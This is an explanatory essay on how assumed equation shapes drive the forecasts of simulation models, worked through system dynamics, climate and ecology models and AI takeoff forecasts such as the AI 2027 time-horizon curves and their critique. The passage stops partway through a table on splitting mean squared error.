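# Testing the Assumed Equations in System-Dynamics and AI Takeoff Models

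## What is a functional form, and why must a simulation assume one?

A simulation model is a set of equations that a computer steps forward through time. People build such models when experimenting on the real system would be slow, dangerous or impossible. They might use one to estimate how an epidemic would respond to closing schools, or how far a carbon tax would slow warming. Over the past few years, a fairly small group of economists and AI researchers has built similar models for AI, called takeoff models, which simulate how fast AI capabilities grow once AI helps to do AI research.

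The functional form of an equation is its shape, such as a straight line, an exponential, a power law or an S-curve. Modellers often choose the shape of each equation in these models by judgement, because the data that could settle it are sparse or do not exist yet, and the forecast can depend heavily on that choice.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

System dynamics, a method that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s, provides the plainest vocabulary for such models. It represents a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is an amount that has built up, such as the water in a bath or the carbon dioxide in the air. A flow, such as water running from a tap or down a drain, changes a stock over time. The method's founder, Forrester (2009), argues in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* that every system contains only these two kinds of variable.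 Company accounts have the same structure, with stocks on the balance sheet and the flows that change them on the profit and loss statement.

Feedback occurs when a stock influences its own flow. Someone filling a glass closes the tap as the water nears the top, so the level controls the flow and the flow changes the level. This loop steers the stock towards a goal. A reinforcing loop instead pushes a stock further in the direction it is already going. For example, more animals have more young, which makes more animals. Takeoff models have a reinforcing loop at their centre, in which better AI does more research and the research makes better AI.

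People are bad at working out even the simplest cases in their heads. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes a task in which MIT graduate students saw a graph of the water entering and leaving a bath and had to sketch the water level. Only 36 per cent got it right, even though the task involved no feedback. Errors like these are the standard argument for using a computer. The argument is good, but it covers only the arithmetic, because a computer will calculate the consequences of wrong equations as accurately as those of right ones.

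A policy simulation changes one rule in a model and compares the runs. Forrester once added a perfect, free job-training programme to a model of a city, moving people from the unskilled and underemployed group into skilled work. Unemployment went up. Firms in the model stopped doing their own training, which cancelled about half of the benefit. The extra skilled workers pushed others back into the unskilled group, which cancelled nearly another half, and the programme's fame drew in jobless people from other cities. When Forrester showed the runs to a group from Boston business and politics, one of them remarked that Detroit had the country's best training programme and its fastest-rising unemployment. The example shows that these models are good for finding mechanisms nobody had thought of. It is much weaker as evidence that training raises unemployment, because whether unemployment rises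 or falls in the model depends on the size of three assumed responses, and the remark about Detroit does not test any of them.

### Shapes and numbers

To simulate the glass, a modeller has to write down how the hand on the tap responds to the level. Suppose the glass starts empty, has a capacity of 250 ml, and is measured only once, when it contains 150 ml after three seconds. One modeller assumes a constant flow that stops when the glass is full, and 50 ml a second fits the measurement exactly. Another assumes that the flow is proportional to the space left, and a rate of about 0.305 per second fits just as well. "Constant until full" and "proportional to the space left" are functional forms. The 50 and the 0.305 are parameters, the numbers inside an equation. After five seconds, the glass is full in the first model and contains 196 ml in the second, and no choice of rate turns one curve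 into the other.

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model matches known data or expert estimates, and both modellers have done it perfectly. Validation means checking whether the model is good enough for its purpose, and it has to include tests that the model could fail. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) asks "Are we solving the right equations?" and insists on data that the modeller has not used in calibration. For the glass, a second reading at five seconds would be enough. Without such data, a good fit is little evidence that the equations are right. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) points out that several sets of parameter values may match the same record, and that a model which matches on one output may still fail on others. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*,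 thought that no model ever had been or would be thoroughly validated, and preferred words like "useful" and "illuminating".

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which equations are right, rather than about the numbers in them. Wrong equations can sometimes be detected. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) looks for mismatches with observation that no parameter values can remove, after allowing for the known uncertainties. Such a mismatch is evidence against the equations, but finding none is only weak evidence for them, as the glass example shows.

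For example, in the early 1990s the economist William Nordhaus built DICE, an influential model that joins the economy to the climate. In its first version, a constant fraction of the excess carbon dioxide, 1/120, left the air each year. Sterman objected that forests and oceans fill up, so the fraction should fall as carbon accumulates. Replacing 120 with 150 would not fix this, because the fraction would still be constant. The assumption also affected Nordhaus's estimate that 64 per cent of emissions stay in the air, because the regression he ran on annual data took the 1/120 removal rate as given. According to Sterman, even a basic correction raises the warming that a given amount of emissions causes, which counts against the model's conclusion that the best carbon tax is a low one.

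### Why the data seldom settle the shape

Modellers of automated research mostly cannot yet take more measurements to test the equations they assume. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, presents Thomas Kwa's deliberately simple model of when AI will automate AI development. The model needs a curve linking the capability of AI systems to the share of AI research tasks they can do. Kwa chose the logistic, an S-curve that climbs from 0 to 1, as "the simplest choice" for a quantity with those limits. The shape also has some reasoning behind it, since once AI does more than half the work, each further gain in capability plausibly automates a constant fraction of what remains. The parameter values are "basically educated guesses". Kwa would have liked to check the model against the years before 2026 but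 thought this probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. No statistical technique can make up for that shortage of data.

Longer records would not be enough if the inputs keep moving together. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that the number of human researchers (L) and the computing power for experiments (E) have both grown about threefold a year. If both are set to 1 at the start, research output might be the square root of L × E. It might also be L^0.9 × E^0.1, in which people matter far more than machines, or the smaller of L and E, in which increasing only one from equal levels adds nothing. While L and E stay equal, all three formulas give the same output every year. If AI then multiplied the research workforce by ten while computing power stayed fixed, output would rise 3.2-fold under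 the first formula, 7.9-fold under the second, and not at all under the third. Cunningham and colleagues mention one attempt to separate the effects of labour and computing power by using changes in their relative prices, but its findings were inconclusive.

Takeoff models describe AI systems more capable than any in the record, so their forecasts depend on a part of the curve where there are no data. Even a close fit to a long history does not guarantee that the curve will hold beyond the data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recalls that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. Its growth had begun to slow within about a decade of the 1960 paper.

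Forrester defended using judgement in these conditions because most of what people know about a school or a company is in their heads and very little of it is recorded as numbers, so a modeller who uses only the numbers throws away the best information. This seems right about which things affect which, and in what direction, but less convincing about curvature. An experienced research manager may well know that doubling a team less than doubles its output, but is unlikely to know whether the exponent is 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody has experience of a laboratory in which AI does all the research.

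### One equation, three futures

How much can the shape matter? Let A stand for AI capability, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

dA/dt = A^p

The left side is the speed at which A grows, and p sets how strongly present capability feeds that speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats this as the standard form in recent work on AI that improves AI. To solve it, divide both sides by A^p and integrate from the starting point. For any p other than 1 the result is

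A^(1 − p) = 1 + (1 − p)t

With p = 0.5 this gives A = (1 + t/2)², and with p = 1.5 it gives A = 1/(1 − t/2)². The case p = 1 has to be solved separately and gives the exponential A = e^t.

| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

At t = 0.2 the highest and lowest values differ by about 2 per cent, which a rough measure of AI capability could easily miss. By t = 1.9 they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

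The exponent p determines whether doubling times lengthen, stay constant or shrink. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 0.83 units of time and the next takes 1.17, so A keeps rising, but by a smaller and smaller percentage. With p = 1, every doubling takes 0.69, and growth is exponential. With p = 1.5, the doublings take 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 and so on, each about 71 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many of them fit into 2 units of time, so growth accelerates without limit and A becomes infinite at t = 2. For any p above 1, this happens at t = 1/(p − 1), which is very sensitive to p near 1. It is t = 10 for p = 1.1 and t = 100 for p = 1.01. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something the equation leaves out would take over first, and the serious claim is about growth before that point.

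Economists would call p an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If A rises by 1 per cent, its speed of growth rises by about p per cent. Cunningham and colleagues sort growth into the same three regimes according to whether this elasticity is below, at or above 1. As they note, the elasticity need not stay constant, so measuring it once may not be enough to tell which regime growth will follow.

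But p is a parameter within one family of shapes, the power laws, and the choice of family is also an assumption. Ord points to growth rules such as dA/dt = A log A, which outgrow every exponential but stay finite at every date. A slight variant, dA/dt = A(1 + log A), starts at the same speed as the three curves in the table. It gives 1.25 at t = 0.2, about 295 at t = 1.9 and about 595 at t = 2, and it never becomes infinite. Its elasticity starts at 2 and falls towards 1 but never reaches it. A researcher who measured that elasticity at any moment would find it above 1 and, assuming a power law, would wrongly predict that A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form. An elasticity above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion.

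Takeoff models contain many more equations than this, and their builders use them to estimate dates, such as when AI will fully automate coding and how long after that superintelligence would follow. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) succeeds the model behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumed a curve for the length of tasks AI can complete. Only some of the new model's parameter values are based on data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Modellers usually handle guesses with Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with parameters drawn at random from stated ranges and reporting the spread of results. METR's simple model has eight parameters, and its graphs show 40 such runs, most of which reach 99 per cent automation of AI research by the early to mid 2030s.

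A spread of this kind accurately shows uncertainty about the numbers, but not about the functional form, because every run uses the same equations. If p in the worked example is drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5, about half the runs will approach infinity at some finite date. However many runs there are, none will follow the curve that accelerates forever without reaching infinity at any finite date.

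## How can curves that fit the same data give opposite forecasts?

Most forecasts of AI agents now start from METR's time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the length of task, in human time, at which each model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Its 80 per cent horizon, defined the same way, is shorter. Between 2019 and early 2025 the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months, and it seemed to be growing faster towards the end.

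In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* with a model that extended this record. The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends a curve until it reaches a threshold, the time horizon judged long enough for that job. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland put the threshold at ten years of human work and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. Each gave a little under half of his probability to an exponential curve and about as much to a superexponential one, whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

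### Ten per cent off every doubling

"Superexponential" covers infinitely many curves. The project described its own with a rule in words, that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and left the equation out. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, supplied it. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.) Call the starting horizon H0, the length of the first doubling T0 and the reduction a. The doublings then take T0, T0(1 − a), T0(1 − a)² and so on, and the first n of them add up to

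t = T0 [1 − (1 − a)^n] / a

Solving for n and putting the result into H = H0 × 2^n gives

H(t) = H0 (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks. When the bracket reaches zero, at t = T0/a, the horizon is infinite. This is the power-law growth of the previous section, dA/dt = A^p, with p of about 1.15.

The project's central values were an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling time (T0) of 4.5 months and a reduction (a) of 0.1. With these values, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around January 2029. Varying T0 across the project's range of 2.5 to 9 months moves that date to between 25 and 90 months after the start. The original simulations did not vary a, though it affects the date just as much.

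T0/a does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. With the central values, an AI that began at 15 nanoseconds would take 44 of the 45 months to reach 15 minutes, then go from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month.

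In the AI Futures Project's late-2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argues that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under this rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years, and the horizon becomes infinite after about 163 years. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, which combines a starting horizon and a first doubling time that no believer in the curve would combine. But the forecast date is no firmer, because T0 is still estimated from the slope across a few recent models and a is still a guess.

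### Two fits to eleven points

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, which at the time came to 11 points. One was the project's superexponential with its parameters set free. The best fit had H0 = 9.5 minutes, T0 = 0.3855 years and a = 0.0838. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", has a quadratic in the exponent:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(At² + Bt)

with H0 = 9.5 minutes, A = 0.1 and B = 2.17, and t in years. (With base 2, these parameters reproduce the dates that titotal reads off the curve.) Quadexp is superexponential too, because the number of doublings per year keeps rising, but it rises by the same amount each year and the horizon is finite at every date. Each curve has three fitted parameters, so neither can claim to be simpler.

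Taking April 2025 as the start, the two formulas give these 80 per cent horizons:

| Date | Fitted superexponential | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 0.77 seconds | 0.83 seconds |
| April 2022 | 10.7 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| April 2024 | 2.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| April 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| April 2028 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| April 2029 | 800 working years | 200 hours |
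| January 2030 | past infinity | 960 hours |

In the years with data, the curves stay within about 12 per cent of each other, far less than the error on any single measurement. Five years later, one formula has broken down and the other gives a value of about half a year of work. More careful fitting would not have helped, because both curves already fit about as well as the data allow.

titotal also drew six curves, each with a story to justify it. A recent burst of growth might be the new normal, for example, or the last gasp before a plateau. Five of the six reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, at dates from mid-2026 to 2035. The sixth is an S-curve that levels off. titotal endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on its own blog, so the two sides agree that the data leave the shape open. They disagree about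 whether anything else can close it.

### What METR measured afterwards

Later data are harder to use to choose between the curves because METR has changed the tasks behind its estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Human testers had timed only five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. With the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the change in tasks. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

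The models soon outgrew the larger task set too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a February estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to fit almost any curve. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used new and harder tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. But a rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be little more than one doubling in nine months, far slower than one every 3.6 months. Either the February estimate was too high or the new tasks changed the scale, so estimates from different task sets should not be combined on one curve without re-estimating the older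 models.

With that caution, here is what the rival curves implied for November 2026, leaving out any effect of AI on the speed of research:

| Curve, starting in April 2025 | 80% horizon, November 2026 | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* superexponential | 9.2 hours | 2.6 months |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 4.7 hours | 4.5 months |
| titotal's fitted superexponential | 4.5 hours | 3.0 months |
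| titotal's quadexp | 2.0 hours | 4.8 months |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 1.6 hours | 7 months |

The 27 hours is a 50 per cent horizon, so it must be converted to an 80 per cent one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 per cent horizon was 3.7 times its 80 per cent horizon. The ratio was 4.6 for OpenAI's o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5, based on figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Dividing 27 hours by ratios in that range gives an 80 per cent horizon of five to seven hours. But the ratio was rising, and if it has since reached ten, the 80 per cent horizon is 2.7 hours.

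The measurement falls in the middle of the table. It counts against the old seven-month trend, and the *AI 2027* curve looks somewhat too fast, but it does not rule out the curves between them. Two of these, titotal's fitted superexponential and the 4.5-month exponential, are only 12 minutes apart in November 2026. In late 2029, the first reaches infinity while the second is at about seven months of work.

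Measurement error further weakens the comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, but there was no data to test this.

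One version of the *AI 2027* curve has clearly failed. It comes from the full model, in which AI also speeds up research, making the curve rise even faster. Using Jurkovic's central values and the published code, titotal found that the forecast time horizon passed a month and a half of work in mid-2026 and ten years of work at the end of 2026. No conversion or correction closes a gap that large between the forecast and measured horizons. But this comparison tests the horizon curve and the research speed-up together, and the speed-up contained a bug.

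Many readers judged the model by another curve, the graph on the *AI 2027* website, which the timelines model had not produced. That graph showed each doubling getting 15 per cent easier, not 10. Lifland confirmed to titotal that it was only a rough illustration. The project later found that its plotting code had applied the 15 per cent to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon, which made growth in 2025 look steeper than intended. When GPT-5 came out with an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter under tdo's post compared this with the four hours the graph showed for the end of 2025 and called it strong evidence against the model. But the model's own central run was lower than the graph in 2025, so the result counted less heavily against the model than against the graph.

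### What a speed-up can show

If horizons doubled every seven months for years and now double every three or four months, a single exponential doesn't fit the whole period. But the speed-up doesn't show that the doubling time will keep shrinking, because a single switch to a faster exponential would look the same in the data until a third rate appeared.

The 2026 figures are the closest we have to a third growth rate, and they show no further shortening of the doubling time. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months, and the November figure was 3.6 months. A LessWrong post about the January update, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. I would not infer a slowdown from this, because the tasks changed and because a slope fitted over many months lags behind a doubling time that is really falling. Still,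 the 2026 figures don't support the view that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was the start of a steadily steepening curve.

Several causes could produce a burst without lasting curvature. The same post credits reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. Its share of computing budgets was growing quickly from a small base, and the post expects the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizeable. Kwa and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, a one-time boost from training models to act as agents. Shorter delays before release can also steepen the line. If companies used to hold a finished model for seven months and now hold it for one, the release dates are closer together than the dates the models were finished, so progress looks faster than it was. The AI Futures Project had cited the shrinking delay as a reason to expect superexponential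 growth, but Lifland agreed to withdraw the argument after titotal pointed out that the shrinking delay counts against such growth.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and instead estimated the curve from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AI's underlying ability rose at a constant rate, its time horizon would grow quickly through the flat stretch and then slow down, and a forecaster who saw only the fast growth would infer a superexponential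 trend.

Unlike the other causes, feedback from AI to AI research could keep going. The main recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. Even so, this would not support the 10 per cent rule, because the *AI 2027* model handles feedback in a separate equation and its horizon curve is supposed to bend upwards even without feedback.

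### Must a horizon become infinite?

The AI Futures Project agrees that the recent speed-up is weak evidence and relies on two conceptual arguments instead. The first starts from the definition of a horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, even with finite abilities, because there is no task length at which it starts to fail. Kwa and colleagues made the same observation about artificial general intelligence. If such an AI arrives after a finite amount of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), the horizon must eventually outgrow any exponential.

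Lifland tests the idea on human coders sped up a hundredfold. Suppose an ordinary coder has a 2 per cent chance of finishing some very long task. In the same time, the fast coder can make a hundred independent attempts, which gives a 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent, chance of at least one success. This exceeds the 80 per cent threshold, provided the coder can recognise a success.

The project's original write-up expressed less confidence, because METR scores success absolutely, not against a human rival. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, it eventually drops below 80 per cent and the horizon is finite. The project still considers this possible but now thinks it less likely. titotal rejects the idea of an infinite horizon because, taken literally, it describes a task that would take a person infinite time. Under the project's definition, though, it means only that no human task is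 too long for the AI. The larger weakness is that the argument, even if sound, doesn't establish when the bend begins. A horizon could double at a constant rate for years and shoot upwards only just before AI overtakes people everywhere. Lifland calls that conceivable but expects an earlier bend, a judgement about timing that doesn't follow from the definition.

The second argument, which does concern timing, is that later doublings should come more easily. Lifland says that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, which are skills that carry over from one long task to another. But titotal doubts this, because an amateur with tutorials can often manage a week-long job while a year-long one needs experience, and AI models have far fewer examples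 of long projects to learn from.

Cotra, who works at METR, offers some support for Lifland. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project of many months usually breaks into pieces lasting a few weeks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. If it did work, the curve would look ordinary up to tasks of a few weeks and then climb very steeply, unlike the curve produced by a constant 10 per cent reduction.

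Lifland's intuitions point the same way. Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what the answers implied for the model. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 93 per cent of the effort of the one before. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 70 per cent. No single value of a matches both. The project tried other functions, found none that was both better and comparably simple, and kept the old one for its next model with a central value of 92 per cent. Fithian's nearly straight line beyond 30 minutes does not support a bend at short horizons, but it does not cover tasks of months or years, where Lifland expects most of the effect.

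### Running the model backwards

A backcast runs a model into the past and compares the result with what happened. titotal did this with the equation for how much AI speeds up research. The published code set the speed-up at 1.1 at the start and, with Lifland's central value, at 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. In between, it rose by equal percentages for equal amounts of progress:

speed = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^s

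where s is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder. For years before the start, s is negative. titotal, using Jurkovic's values, got a speed of about 0.6 for 2022. Since 1 means research without any AI help, the model implied that AI tools had been holding researchers back. Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

The project traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the equal percentages to the gain above 1:

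speed = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^s

Both formulas give 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Halfway between, the first gives 3.06 and the second 1.87. Before the start, at s = −0.3, they give 0.60 and 1.03. The bug therefore amounted to using a different functional form that passes through the same two endpoints, and it produced wrong values for both the past and the future. Correcting it moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

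The corrected model backcasts better. Its research speeds never fall below 1, and they roughly match the average of six people's estimates for past models, though those estimates are opinions, not measurements. The superexponential horizon curve now follows METR's early points fairly well, while the exponential one fits them worse than before. The project's modelers acknowledge that the good fit is due in large part to luck, because nobody had run a backcast before publication. They wrote that they would have found the bug if they had run one.

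In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that titotal in places demanded that backcasts match the past too closely. The project also gives little weight to the earliest points, because METR measured those models on a different kind of short task, and it expects that trends can change. Both are reasonable cautions against fitting noisy horizons too tightly. The research speed of 0.6 is still a flaw, because it conflicted with the forecasters' own beliefs, and that conflict could be detected without any data.

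### The same trouble in a food web

Similar curves can lead to different forecasts even without extrapolation. Gregor Fussmann and Bernd Blasius showed this with a standard ecological model in their 2005 paper *Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure*. The model requires a curve for how much a predator eats at each density of prey. Ecologists know that this curve rises and levels off, but several formulas have that shape, and feeding data seldom show which one is right. Fussmann and Blasius found that formulas with nearly indistinguishable curves gave very different predictions of how much enrichment, meaning extra resources for the prey, would make stable populations begin to boom and crash in cycles.

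A calculation shows how this happens. Let x be the density of prey, and take three feeding curves:

- 3.05x / (1 + 2.68x)
- 1 − e^(−2x)
- 0.99 tanh(1.48x)

Between x = 0 and x = 5 they are never more than 0.12 apart, on a scale where a full predator eats about 1. Suppose that predators turn all they eat into growth and die at a rate of 0.1, and that the prey alone would level off at a density K. The populations settle down if K is below a threshold and cycle if it is above. The threshold is

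K = x(2 − e) / (1 − e)

where x is now the prey density at which predators just replace themselves, and e is the elasticity of the feeding curve at that point. The three elasticities are 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99. They look alike, but the formula divides by 1 − e, and the thresholds come out at about 0.45, 1.1 and 10.

At K = 5, the first two curves give endless cycles and the third gives steady populations. An ecologist could rule out at least one of the curves by enriching a tank to that level and watching the populations, even if no feeding experiment were precise enough to distinguish the curves.

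## Which tests can be applied to a simulation's equations?

The ecologist's tank tests an equation under conditions that the existing data do not cover. System-dynamics modellers have been collecting such tests for decades. In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge published 17 tests, covering a model's structure, its behaviour and the policies it recommends. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* describes these 17 tests as the starting point for later guidelines.

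The industrial engineer Yaman Barlas later put the main tests in order in *Model validation in System Dynamics* (1994). Direct structure tests come first and examine each equation without running the model. Structure-oriented behaviour tests come next and run the model under unusual conditions chosen to expose a wrong equation. Behaviour-pattern tests, which compare ordinary runs with the historical record, come last because a good match means little if the equations are wrong. Barlas's fuller treatment, *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996), finds structure-oriented behaviour tests the most promising because they test the equations and still produce numbers.

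### Reading the equations

The simplest direct test is whether both sides of an equation have the same units, without a constant added only to make them match. In the earlier glass example, a rate of 0.305 per second times a space in millilitres gives millilitres per second, the correct units for a flow. The rival model's constant 50 ml per second also passes, so the test can catch mistakes but can't determine which equation has the right shape.

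Some tests of a model's equations take little time. In *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, Wakeland and Hoarfrost (2005) applied twelve standard tests to a published model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury, recording the hours spent and rating the benefits. One hour checking units revealed missing conversion factors and several scaling factors that corresponded to nothing in the body. Sensitivity analysis took 37 hours and led to no changes in the model. Two hours trying to simulate larger and smaller patients showed that the model would need many design changes to scale easily. The benefit ratings were subjective and came from a single model, but they suggest that modellers may be spending their time on the wrong tests.

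Other direct tests compare an equation with what people already know about the mechanism. Sterman objected on these grounds to the constant rate of carbon removal in DICE, a mistake that can be seen without running the model. Similarly, each parameter should stand for something real, and its value should agree with any existing measurements. The 10 per cent reduction in *AI 2027*'s horizon curve has a clear meaning, but its value cannot yet be tested because there is no independent measurement to compare it with.

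### Pushing a model to extremes

Suppose the person at the tap now fills a 10-litre bucket. The constant-flow model still predicts 50 ml a second, which is slow but believable. The model in which flow is proportional to the space left predicts about three litres a second at the start, far more than a kitchen tap can supply. The two models fitted the original measurement equally well, but imagining a larger container is enough to show that the second is wrong. Putting a ceiling on the flow could fix it.

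An extreme-condition test checks an equation at extreme values, where people often know what should happen even if they are unsure about the middle. A factory without workers makes nothing, and a closed town without infected people has no new infections. A backcast exposed a wrong equation in *AI 2027* in much the same way, by giving a research speed of 0.6 for 2022.

Two other tests also run the model outside its usual conditions. In a behaviour-sensitivity test, the modeller finds the parameters that change the model's behaviour most and considers whether the real system would be as sensitive to them. A modified-behaviour test requires a case in which the real system changed, such as a town closing its schools. The modeller makes the same change in the model and compares the results with what happened in the real system.

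### Three wrong models of one epidemic

In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas checked how well these tests work where the right answer was known, by programming an imaginary epidemic and treating it as reality. People caught the disease, recovered, stayed immune for a while and then became susceptible again, so outbreaks returned about every 32 months in a growing population. Barlas then built three models of this system with deliberate mistakes and compared each with a single series, the number of contagious people.

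All three matched the series well enough to pass the usual comparisons of period, size and trend. One model left out births and deaths and simply added 23 people a month. Its run was almost as close to the "real" record as a second run of the true system with different random noise, so a better match was hardly possible. The flaws appeared only when Barlas changed the conditions:

| Mistake in the model | Change made to both | True system | Flawed model |
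|---|---|---|---|
| Constant inflow replaces births and deaths | Nobody recovers | Cases jump, then decline | Cases jump, then keep rising in mild cycles |
| Immunity never ends | Fertility halves | Slower growth, same rhythm | Gap between outbreaks grows from 35 months to 60 |
| Immunity never ends | No births or deaths | Outbreaks continue | One outbreak, then none |
| Many small simplifications | Immunity lasts 50% longer | Almost no change | Very large, growing swings |

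The model with permanent immunity is the most worrying. If people never lose their immunity, the disease should run out of people to infect, so the imagined modeller raised population growth until enough children were born to sustain it. The model then produced the right output through the wrong mechanism. A health ministry using it would expect a falling birth rate to space out the epidemics, but that would not happen in the true system.

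Forrester gave the general reason in 1961. An "endless variety" of wrong structures can produce the same behaviour, but most of them don't help in designing a better system (quoted in Lane 2015, *Validity is a matter of confidence*). Economic data make this worse. Sterman cites the economist Henry Phelps Brown's complaint that many economic series rise and fall together, so quite different equations fit them well.

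In the demonstration, Barlas could run the true system under any conditions. Other modellers have to rely on experts, theory or a lucky natural experiment to learn how the real system would behave in extreme cases. Doctors can work out what would happen if nobody recovered from a disease, but it is much harder to predict what a laboratory would do if all its researchers were AI systems. The people best placed to guess are often those who chose the model's equations. An extreme-condition test of a takeoff model can therefore catch absurd results, but it is weaker at choosing between believable curves.

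### Splitting the error into three

Matching the record is still a test, and a model that fails it has some explaining to do. The usual measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between simulated and actual values. Sterman recommended splitting it with a formula from the economist Henri Theil. Let M be the mean of a series, s its standard deviation and r the correlation between the two series, with the subscripts S for simulated and A for actual. Then

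mean squared error = (M_S − M_A)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r) s_S s_A

The first term is bias, which is large when the model is too high or too low on average. The second is unequal variation, which is large when the model's trend is too steep or its swings are too big. The third is unequal covariation, which is large when the model and the data don't rise and fall at the same times. Dividing each term by the total gives its share.

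Here is a record of four values, with two models that miss it by the same amount:

| | Values | Bias | Unequal variation | Unequal covariation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 10, 14, 12, 16 | | | | |
| Steep model | 8, 12, 16, 20 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
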